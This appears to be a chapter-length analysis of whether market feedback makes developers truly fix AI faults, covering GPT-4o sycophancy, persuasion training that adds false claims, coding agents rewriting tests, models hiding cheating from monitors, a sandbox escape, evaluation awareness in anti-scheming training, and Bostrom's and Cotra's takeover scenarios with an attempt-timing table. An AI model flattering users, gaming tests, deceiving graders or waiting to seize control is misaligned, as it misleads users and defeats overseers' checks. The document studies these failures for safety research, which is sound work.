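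Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, estimated that 0.1 per cent could mean about 100,000 people. Some of them objected to GPT-5.2 partly because its safeguards checked for signs of health problems and discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o. During a live podcast with Altman that month, one of the hosts said that thousands of messages about the model were arriving. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept". OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on schedule, though developers could still use it through the company's API.

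Many of these users wanted the model back for practical reasons, such as creative work, and not simply for its flattery. OpenAI had already withdrawn the most flattering version in April. But users who disliked the safeguards considered a safer model a worse product. OpenAI completed the change only after most people had moved to newer models and it had fewer customers to lose.

OpenAI responded to complaints within days both times, reducing flattery in April and adding warmth in August. It clearly has an incentive to listen to its users, but that incentive favours whatever the loudest or best-paying users want.

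### Why people prefer an adviser who agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often models flatter people and how people respond. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases. When the models gave a clear verdict on a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the action 47 per cent of the time.

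The Decoder describes a case in which someone hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular reply on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of what the person had done. Those who received approval were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the advice 9 per cent higher in quality and said they were 13 per cent more likely to use the model again.

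In the other two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that a person had written the reply significantly changed its effect on their judgement. When participants wrote to the other party, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a flattering one.

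The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem, because flattery brings people back, but their experiment leaves room for doubt. It compared support with condemnation, because the critical model had instructions to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful adviser who asked how the other person felt might have pleased participants just as much. The researchers didn't test a neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Participants also only said they intended to return, which is weaker evidence than a renewed subscription.

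OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 also shows that flattery can hurt a developer when it becomes obvious. The flattery in the experiments was harder to recognise, and users who think advice is impartial have no reason to complain about flattery. Participants often called the flattering model objective or fair. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that they did so about as often as participants who had talked to the critical model.

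The 11 models were tested between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced most of them. The 11 included GPT-5, which OpenAI had said was less sycophantic than its predecessors. This may well be true, but even the least sycophantic of the 11 sided with users far more often than people did. Later models may have improved further, and repeating the same tests would be the simplest way to find out.

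### Competing for customers, votes and attention

Businesses can also train a model to please their own audiences. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each task, an audience of 20 simulated people compared two messages, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

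The table gives the results of the second version. The researchers used GPT-4o to look for false or misleading claims, and checked its judgements against people's.

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
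| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In five of the six cases, the model became more persuasive and less truthful, despite instructions to stick to the facts. One pitch described a watch case as silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

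Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. About three more in every 1,000 of Llama's sales pitches were misleading. Its social media posts became more accurate while winning more attention, so pleasing an audience doesn't always require deceiving it. In two of the three tasks, though, deception rose slightly alongside success for both models, even though nobody had asked them to deceive.

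The simulation stops at the moment of choice. No customer opens the parcel, returns the watch case or leaves a bad review, so the training includes the reward for a false claim but none of its later consequences. This is realistic for a social media post that people read once and forget, but much less so for a shop that wants its customers to come back.

### Customers who check the results

The six-step argument can still be reasonably defended despite these findings. OpenAI discovered what the GPT-4o update had done because people were using it, and its later models have to pass tests that didn't exist before. People's approval can also be a better guide when they know how things turned out.

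Suppose a shop makes 10 dollars on each watch case. An honest pitch sells 50 cases and a misleading one sells 56, for another 60 dollars. If every returned case costs the shop its profit plus 5 dollars in postage, four returns cancel the gain and a fifth makes the misleading pitch less profitable than the honest one. Training the shop's model on sales after returns would therefore teach it to be more honest than training it on orders alone.

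Business customers often have records that show whether an AI did its work correctly. A travel agency soon learns that a booking failed, because the traveller calls from the airport. An accounting firm can compare an assistant's totals with the bank's records. Financial companies are reluctant to rely on models that invent facts, which suggests that such buyers will pay for accuracy, while someone who wants comfort after a quarrel may not. A developer that earns most of its money from businesses could therefore have better incentives than one that depends on consumers.

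The person who pays isn't always the person who gives the ratings. An employer may buy an assistant for its accuracy while the staff give a thumbs-up to answers that praise their drafts. Users may also learn the results of an answer too late to rate it accurately, or never learn them. Someone who follows flattering advice not to apologise to a friend may never find out that an apology could have saved the friendship.

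AI researchers who use an assistant also judge its work, and they would like their experiments to succeed. If the assistant makes a weak method look promising, they may approve of the work and train the next model on that approval long before anyone finds the mistake.

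## Whether developers repair the cause or the symptom

When a coding assistant rewrites a test to make it pass, its developer can stop complaints about this in several ways, only some of which make the assistant more honest. The fifth step of the argument is that developers repair the cause of a fault rather than just suppress the symptom.

### Four depths of repair

The quickest repair is to add an instruction or a filter and leave the model unchanged. The developer can put "do not edit the tests" in the system prompt or block changes to test files, which might take an afternoon. But the model still has a tendency to cheat, and the cheating returns wherever the instruction is missing or the filter doesn't apply.

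A developer can also train against the observed behaviour by penalising rewritten tests and rewarding honest attempts. This changes the model itself, but what the model learns depends on which cheating the graders catch.

A deeper repair corrects the training task that taught the model to cheat. Developers train coding models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the models attempt programming tasks and receive a reward when the tests pass. If a model can pass by editing the tests, training rewards it for doing so. The developer can lock the test files, add hidden tests or drop the task.

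The most thorough repair changes what the model aims to do. A model that aims to fix a bug has no reason to exploit a loophole, even one that nobody has thought of. Developers don't know how to give a model such an aim directly, and indirect methods can backfire. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work at Anthropic by Hu, Wright and colleagues, found that training a model on documents that merely discuss reward hacking could make reward hacking either more or less common.

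All these repairs can produce the same score on the test that prompted them. Suppose a model cheats in 40 per cent of tasks that contain a loophole, and each repair reduces this to 5 per cent for the loophole that customers complained about. The differences might appear only under other conditions:

| Repair | Known loophole | Known loophole, no added instruction | New kind of loophole |
|---|---|---|---|
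| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Added instruction | 5% | 40% | 25% |
| Training against the observed behaviour | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Corrected training task or changed aim | 5% | 5% | 5% |

It takes longer to tell whether the developer has changed the model's aim or only corrected the task. If the developer later trains the model on new tasks and one has an undiscovered loophole, a model that had only never been rewarded for cheating may start to cheat, while a model that aims to do the job properly should resist for longer.

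Cheaply repairing the symptom can also remove the financial reason to repair the cause. Suppose complaints about faked tests put $10 million of profit at risk, and correcting the training tasks would stop all the complaints for $5 million. The correction would be worth making. But if an added instruction stops 90 per cent of the complaints at almost no cost, correcting the tasks afterwards would still cost $5 million and protect only the remaining $1 million, so a company that cares only about profit would just add the instruction.

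### Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its successors

Reward hacking in coding is a good test of how developers respond to feedback, because customers can see the fault and have complained about it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and programmers soon objected that it forced tests to pass. The company already knew about the problem. Its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the document on risks and test results released with the model, discusses reward hacking by coding agents.

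According to a passage quoted in the forum post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, the model usually cheated by writing code that returned the exact values the tests expected, and sometimes by changing the tests. It typically did so after several attempts at a real solution had failed. Anthropic's evaluations revealed the behaviour, which user testing had missed because it was infrequent in normal use. The company could reduce it by telling the model to write general solutions, and customers could add the same instruction. Bowman recounts that Anthropic had also partly corrected the fault by adjusting the model's training.

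When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it said they were 65 per cent less likely than Sonnet 3.7 to take such shortcuts in tasks susceptible to them. If Sonnet 3.7 had cheated in 30 of every 100 such tasks, its successors would still have cheated in about 10. Anthropic (2025) later corrected the two models' system card results for one set of coding tests, the "impossible tasks".

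A model that passes the tests for an impossible task must have cheated. Anthropic gives models such tasks both with and without an instruction not to cheat, which helps in judging whether a repair fixed the cause or only the symptom. The table combines results from *Reward Hacking* and an All Things How article, which both summarize Anthropic's 2026 system cards.

| Model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with the instruction |
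|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated on impossible programming tasks as often as Opus 4.6 when neither was told not to, but only a third as often when both were. It had apparently become better at following the instruction but no less inclined to cheat by default. Mythos Preview improved in both conditions, which suggests a change in the underlying tendency to cheat. All three models still cheated often, but these tasks are designed to tempt them, and programmers rarely set impossible tasks on purpose.

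An instruction can also fail to reduce cheating at all. In a similar test where models operated a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated in 24 per cent of impossible tasks without the instruction and 31.6 per cent with it. For Mythos Preview, however, the instruction reduced cheating from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent.

### Measurements by outsiders

The Center for AI Safety, an independent non-profit, built the CheatBench benchmark to measure how often agents take illegitimate shortcuts, and found large differences between developers. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate, at 11 per cent, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39 per cent. Gemini and DeepSeek models cheated 75 per cent of the time and Grok 78 per cent. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the benchmark, said that simple instructions such as "Do your own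 work" can sometimes help.

The security company Gray Swan published another comparison in late 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test had only 25 scenarios. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments itself and controls their conclusions.

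The low rates show that developers can make reward hacking much rarer, at least in tests like these. The high rates are evidence against the claim that commercial pressure forces developers to do this. More than a year after the complaints about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, models from Google and xAI still cheated in about half or more of Gray Swan's runs, even though both companies sell coding models to the same kinds of customers as Anthropic and OpenAI.

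Even the better developers' models do worse on other tests. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models and two Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks with clear rules, running each model 475 times. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five broke the rules without being prompted to, in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of their runs. OpenAI's rate hardly improved, from 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberScoop adds that the models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning.

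Developers might remove the loopholes from their tests and mistakenly think they have fixed the model. Tests that use real software are especially prone to loopholes because the correct answer is often public. NIST, the US standards agency, described agents that could look up a newer version of the code in which the bug was already fixed. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models problems they had not seen before, in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still looked for it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, then the version-control system's underlying storage, and then the rest of the computer for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems.

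An example shows why training could produce this pattern. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing the tests, gets nothing for failing them, and loses 1 point if a monitor catches it cheating. Cheating passes the tests unless the monitor catches it. The monitor catches 90 per cent of obvious cheating but only 20 per cent of well-hidden cheating.

| What the model does | Average reward, easy problem | Average reward, hard problem |
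|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Cheats obviously | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Hides its cheating | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Training with the penalty rewards honest work most on easy problems and hidden cheating most on hard ones. A developer that looked only for obvious cheating would think the penalty had worked. If the developer instead closed the loophole, so that cheating never passed the tests, hidden cheating would get an average reward of −0.2, and honest work would get more on both kinds of problem.

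Gui blames the cheating on training environments that leak their answers, not on the models' intelligence. His experiment didn't examine how the models had learned to cheat, so it can't establish the cause. Studies in which researchers deliberately train a model to cheat provide better evidence.

### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat at coding tasks and then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments, where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because nobody trained the model to misbehave in those other ways.

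MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, using human feedback on conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in similar conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. A developer that tested the model only in conversation would have thought the repair was complete.

Three other remedies did better. Two were preventing the model from cheating and using more varied safety training. The third and strangest was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still learned to cheat but no longer became misaligned in other ways. A plausible explanation is that a model learns to break rules more generally when it cheats against instructions, but not when it cheats with permission. Because inoculation prompting changes what the model learns from a faulty task, it could help when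 a developer has missed some loopholes.

The result has been only partly reproducible. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), repeated the experiment at AISI with four openly available models. The models often learned to cheat, but other misbehaviour followed inconsistently. In one of the worst cases, a small model misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials on a test called Frame Colleague but in at most 5.5 per cent on each of the other three tests. A second training run of the same model gave 39 per cent on Frame Colleague. Inoculation prompting also gave less clear results, and models that had received such prompts had the highest rates of misbehaviour on two tests. The models were smaller than Anthropic's and had only a few ways to cheat, which they may have memorised without learning anything more general.

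Developers often penalise a model during training for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Golechha and colleagues also noticed that, with a larger penalty, some models still cheated but wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. A developer who read only the reasoning might have concluded that a repair had made the cheating less common. The researchers had few runs to compare and treat this finding as tentative.

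*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a later study at Anthropic, used a much stronger model. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments with known loopholes, to approximate what would happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The model they started from never made an unauthorised attack, so the flawed training is a likely cause.

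The model seemed aligned when no grader was apparent and misbehaviour would earn nothing. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or earn rewards beyond its current task. This is somewhat reassuring about its aims, but it also makes repairs harder to check, because normal alignment tests barely distinguished this model from a safe one. Qi and colleagues recommend searching training environments for loopholes, monitoring what models do in training, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from loopholes that remain. They expect reward hacking to become harder to eliminate as models improve.

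### Training against covert actions

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025, describes how Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to train models not to deceive people. They studied covert actions, such as withholding relevant information or deliberately doing badly in a test. They taught OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini written principles against this behaviour and trained them to consider the principles before acting. In tests that differed from the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

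A fall that large, in unfamiliar situations, would normally suggest a deep repair. But the models often mentioned in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and such awareness can itself make covert actions less common, as Hobbhahn reported. The measured rate depends on how often a model suspects a test:

measured rate = *a* × rate when it suspects a test + (1 − *a*) × rate when it doesn't

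Suppose a model acts covertly in 2 per cent of cases when it suspects a test and 20 per cent when it doesn't. If training raises the share of evaluation cases in which it suspects a test from 40 to 90 per cent and changes nothing else, the measured rate of covert action falls from 12.8 to 3.8 per cent. In real use, where the model might suspect a test only 5 per cent of the time, the rate would be 19.1 per cent.

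The training probably did more than make the model more aware of being tested. Greater awareness alone could reduce the rate of covert action to 0.4 per cent only if the model almost always suspected a test and almost never acted covertly when it suspected one. But the researchers could not rule out that awareness explained part of the fall. Better training and better concealment both lower the observed rate, so a developer needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as records of real use or an examination of the model's internal workings.

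### Patches and underlying faults

In July 2026, Mowshowitz wrote about an unreleased OpenAI model that had broken out of its sandbox, the closed computing environment meant to contain it. He praised OpenAI for pausing its use of the model and publishing an account of the incident. He thinks that using such failures to find the underlying problem can work, but he compares developers who "patch the marginal issue over and over" to people sitting on a time bomb.

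Mowshowitz thought the underlying problem was that the model would get around its restrictions whenever that helped it finish a task. In his view, better monitoring and better memory for instructions add worthwhile protection but don't solve that problem. If a model keeps looking for holes in its sandbox, its developer should expect a more capable successor to find holes that this model missed.

Others are more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks alignment is much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic adds that researchers can practise on models they have deliberately made misaligned. MacDiarmid's experiment, for example, let researchers compare remedies for a fault whose cause they knew. Mowshowitz's objection applies to developers that learn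 from each failure only how to prevent that particular one.

His distinction is sound, but it can be hard to act on because developers may not be able to identify the underlying fault. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during evaluations, Anthropic investigated why one of them, Mythos 5, had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. The company examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause. The biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more common over time, so the training tasks did not seem to reward it directly.

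Anthropic found a partial remedy. Adding more training environments devoted to alignment reduced biased reasoning in a test that the company had kept separate from the training, so the remedy did more than correct the behaviour seen in one incident. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. But Anthropic is unsure what caused the improvement in its newer models, so it can't easily tell when that improvement will stop.

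### Repairs by automated researchers

Developers may find better repairs by having AI systems try many more of them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its safety training). A larger Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to repair ten faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking.

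Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result. For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the repair had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore have closed 75 per cent of the gap. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests of each fault by taking their geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* results. A repair that closed 90 per cent of the gap on one test and none on another would score zero, which discouraged the agents from fixing only one symptom.

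For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The repairs generally also worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise. Most of the agents' methods trained the model on corrected versions of its own behaviour. Training against observed behaviour can evidently do more than suppress a symptom if the examples and tests are varied enough.

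Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents also did better than people, closing 85 per cent of the gap for deception compared with 20 per cent. The human entries were 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten faults. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison mainly shows the value of cheap repetition, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150.

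In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65 per cent, close to the 72 per cent the released version reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had guided its search with the same kind of audit that produced this score, so it is a less independent measure than a result on an unseen test.

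All ten main repairs reduced the models' scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The repair for reward hacking also reduced a maths score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues accepted these losses because their samples were too small to distinguish them reliably from chance, but they acknowledge that their check could only rule out a collapse in ability. A company selling a coding assistant might refuse a repair that made the assistant noticeably worse at following instructions.

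The study also didn't test whether models faked software tests, the fault that programmers had complained about, so it is unknown whether the same repair would stop it. Its measures of reward hacking included choices about how to earn a stated reward, opportunities to tamper with a grading rubric, and decisions in text-based adventure games. The researchers didn't check whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, where coding models learn much of their cheating.

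The automated researchers also cheated sometimes. A monitor confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, an agent tested the same method again, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. None of the repairs that the human researchers reported as the best for a fault came from cheating. They warn that an agent more intent on reward could manipulate the tests or select only its most favourable results, and that their monitor might miss this.

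The method also works only on faults that somebody has already recognised and can measure. If a fault is new, or so minor in present models that nobody has written a test for it, the agents have no score to improve.

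## Whether repairs hold in more capable systems

A developer may train a coding assistant until it no longer rewrites tests on any task that customers give it or the developer's staff can invent. The sixth step of the argument also requires the repair to hold when a stronger successor runs experiments, supervises other agents and approves its own work. Two bloggers argued about this in 2026, and their exchange covers most of the points of disagreement.

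### Aeroplanes and flying saucers

Decker criticised AI 2040, a proposal for developers everywhere to slow down once their systems were highly capable and use those systems to study alignment before continuing. He doubted that setting aside time for alignment research would achieve much. He argued that engineers have no grand theory of why aeroplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require inspections that prevent similar crashes. Engineers also test designs in advance, build in redundancy and watch for small deviations. They don't study how to keep flying saucers from crashing, and if somebody invents one, they will test and patch it in the same way.

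Decker supports this with the history of his subject. In the 2000s, people on the forum LessWrong worried about AI doing things that nobody wanted, but they imagined a self-contained program that acted like a person and apparently did not foresee machine learning. Decker concludes that nobody can align code before it is written. He also thinks an aligned AI is simply a capable one, because developers use the same techniques to produce both qualities. He would use other AI systems to supervise those that people can't understand, and he compares the result to a dictatorship that can see its citizens' motives.

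Patching works for aeroplanes partly because their faults usually have separate causes, so engineers can fully repair an engine even if the rudder is defective. A cracked engine part is also no harder to detect during an inspection than at other times. After a crash, investigators can study the wreckage while other aeroplanes stay on the ground.

AI faults are less clearly separate. A rewritten test, an invented search result and a stolen answer key could all come from one tendency to get a good score by any available means. If a model has 20 recognisable faults with separate causes, a developer that repairs 19 has one left. If all 20 share a cause, suppressing 19 leaves that cause in place, and it can produce new faults when the next model gets new tools. The evidence is mixed. Reward hacking has returned in one generation of coding models after another, as one would expect from a common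 cause, but Anthropic found no single root cause when it investigated Mythos 5.

Redundancy has the same difficulty. A second engine on an aircraft protects passengers because two engines seldom fail for the same reason at once. A developer that uses one copy of a model to check another gets less protection, because both copies had the same training and can fail for the same reason. One reader replied to Decker that the monitors would also be weaker than the systems they watched, and that nobody can yet read an AI system's motives with confidence.

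### Would it work on a person?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Decker in September 2026 with a story in which Decker falls into Hell and becomes a slave. The demons are too strong for him to fight, but they are so slow that an hour of his work would take them weeks. They beat him for making mistakes, and harder for trying to escape, until he stops doing either. Then he learns that they plan to make a million copies of him and of each of his dozen or so friends. About ten thousand demons will own about ten million people, and the demons are developing potions to make those people stronger than themselves.

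Decker asks three demons why they don't fear a slave revolt. One replies that beatings have worked so far and will work on any new problem. Another dismisses armchair theorising, saying demons can learn to control stronger slaves only by dealing with them. The third trusts capitalism, because slave traders will have to buy insurance and insurers will charge careless traders more. When Decker asks whether slaves might obey until the demons can no longer punish them, the third demon beats him for thinking it and considers the matter settled. Alexander challenges anyone who proposes an easy method of alignment to ask whether it would work on them.

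The story persuasively illustrates that obedience from someone who expects a beating is poor evidence of how he will behave when nobody can beat him. But Decker already wants his freedom when he arrives in Hell, so the story assumes part of what it needs to prove. An AI system gets whatever aims it has from its training, so its developer might in principle produce one with no wish to escape.

Alexander anticipates the objection that he is treating AI as human. He replies that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had already had ordinary alignment training, and that aeroplanes don't conspire to cheat a wind-tunnel test. He places AI systems somewhere between aeroplanes and people. He also says that a real revolt would require a longer-lasting task, a better grasp of their own situation and greater abilities than these agents had. In July they took few steps to hide from people, although they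 worked hard to deceive the software that scored them.

Alexander's account of training is stronger than the story because it doesn't need a captive with earlier wishes. If parents punish a child for stealing biscuits, the child may stop liking biscuits, become afraid of punishment, come to believe that stealing is wrong, or learn to steal unseen. Penalties in training likewise make an AI system misbehave less often, but nobody knows in detail what else they change. If developers reward success even on impossible tasks and penalise only the cheating they catch, training favours cheating without getting caught. Alexander borrows Kokotajlo's comparison to an honest businessman in a crooked industry, who loses out whenever he is honest and so ends up cheating and finding an excuse for it.

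Some people stay honest in such industries, and Alexander accepts that training could produce equally durable virtue. He objects that present methods mostly make misbehaviour rarer on the task at hand and leave the harder problem of producing durable virtue to chance.

### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same danger in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage republished as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines decades in which AI systems drive vehicles and fly military drones. Occasionally a lorry drives into oncoming traffic or a drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgement, engineers build smarter systems, and the accidents become less frequent. The public concludes from years of data that smarter AI is safer.

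Bostrom imagines a future in which people who predicted disaster have been wrong many times and large industries depend on further progress. Researchers test a much more general AI in a closed environment, and its behaviour improves as it becomes more intelligent. When they let it out, it turns against them. He summarises the change as "when dumb, smarter is safer; yet when smart, smarter is more dangerous". He calls such a reversal a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then pursues its own goals once it is too strong for anyone to stop.

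Most of the six-step argument holds in this story. Useful work comes first, people notice the accidents, the accidents are costly, and engineers make the roads safer. But the accidents came from errors of judgement, which greater intelligence reduces, whereas a conflict between the AI's goals and people's becomes more dangerous as the AI becomes more intelligent. Decker's claim that an aligned AI is simply a capable one therefore fits a car that misreads a junction much better than a system that understands its instructions and has a reason to ignore them.

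A treacherous turn can happen without deceit. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving useful answers, being pleasant and earning money, and it gets better at all of these. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. It had no hidden plan before then, so even a perfect lie detector would not have caught the problem.

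In another of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI malfunctions on purpose. It expects its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, so it fails in a way that leads them to a reassuring but false conclusion about how AI works. They then trust the successor more. No known system has done this, and it would take extraordinary foresight. Bostrom shows how a long record of successful repairs could mislead people, but not how likely that is.

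### Training that makes behaviour look safe

*Without specific countermeasures* (Cotra, 2022) explained how ordinary training methods might produce such a system. Cotra imagined a company that trains a model on a wide range of tasks, using human feedback and other scores, until it can do scientific research. She assumed that this method would be powerful enough to do so, that the company would keep building the strongest model it could, and that it would work hard on everyday safety but take only obvious precautions against a takeover. She made the last two assumptions to see what would follow, and she thought AI would probably develop more gradually than in her scenario.

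In Cotra's scenario, the model knows by the end of its training that it is a model and understands what its graders like. Graders have some mistaken beliefs, so a false answer sometimes gets more reward than a true one. Cotra suggests that a model trained by the medieval Catholic Church would have got more reward by hiding its discovery that the Earth goes round the Sun. Training therefore favours a model that does whatever looks good to its graders, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", over one that is always honest. On most tasks the two models would act the same way, because honest work usually looks good too.

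She expected standard repairs to deal with prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and agents that delete a company's code, all of which make a model hard to sell. In her scenario, commercial pressure therefore improves the product, and a company that cared about safety could release the model in good conscience. But the repairs only change which behaviour earns the most reward, so the model would still have reason to deceive its graders wherever they remained mistaken.

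If the company catches the model trying to take control and penalises it, Cotra expects the penalty to make the model more patient. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a system gains *G* if it takes control and loses *L* if it tries and fails. It does better by trying when its chance of success, *p*, satisfies:

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

If *G* is 100, the size of the penalty determines which generation of models tries first:

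| Generation | Chance of success | Penalty of 10 | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | Behaves | Behaves | Behaves |
| Second | 10% | Tries | Behaves | Behaves |
| Third | 60% | Tries | Tries | Behaves |
| Fourth | 95% | Tries | Tries | Tries |

With the smallest penalty, the second generation tries and fails nine times out of ten, which gives the developer a clear warning. With the largest penalty, no generation tries until the fourth, whose attempt succeeds 19 times out of 20.

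This assumes that the penalty leaves the system's goal unchanged. If training instead reduced *G* from 100 to 1, a penalty of 100 would be enough to stop all four generations from trying. That would be a real repair, but the developer would see no attempts in the first three generations, just as with the largest penalty and an unchanged goal.

Holden Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which early AI customer service systems give false information, offer dangerous advice and insult people. Companies train them to stop, and as far as anyone can tell, it works. Some people then celebrate that "the market takes care of it", reasoning that a company can't sell an unsafe product.

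Later, AI systems do much of the research on AI. Some fake data to make a new algorithm look better, and others steal money because their developers told them to earn it. The companies use the same remedy, and recorded incidents become rare. In an imaginary debate, one person points to a chart showing fewer incidents as models become more powerful, and predicts that a big enough model would have almost none. The other replies that the chart would look the same if the models were becoming more patient and cunning.

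How much such a chart should reassure anyone depends on how differently the two kinds of model would behave:

odds of real repair afterwards = odds beforehand × P(clean record | repaired) / P(clean record | concealing)

Suppose a model is equally likely to have been repaired or to be concealing its faults, and that a repaired model would go a year without a visible failure 95 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a concealing one. A year without a visible failure then raises the probability of a real repair only from 50 to about 54 per cent. More such years would add less evidence than repeating this calculation suggests, because a model that can hide its faults for one year can probably hide them for another.

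Karnofsky compares the first difficulty to testing the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he hid his drug use so well. He compares another to King Lear, who had to use his daughters' behavior while he held power to predict how they would treat him once they had it. More customers might eventually expose a system that hides its misbehavior, since somebody may notice a slip. But they can't show how a system would behave with real power unless they give it that power. Karnofsky offers his scenario to illustrate the danger, not to prove that it will happen, and the scenario assumes that the world prepares very little.

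### The first critical attempt

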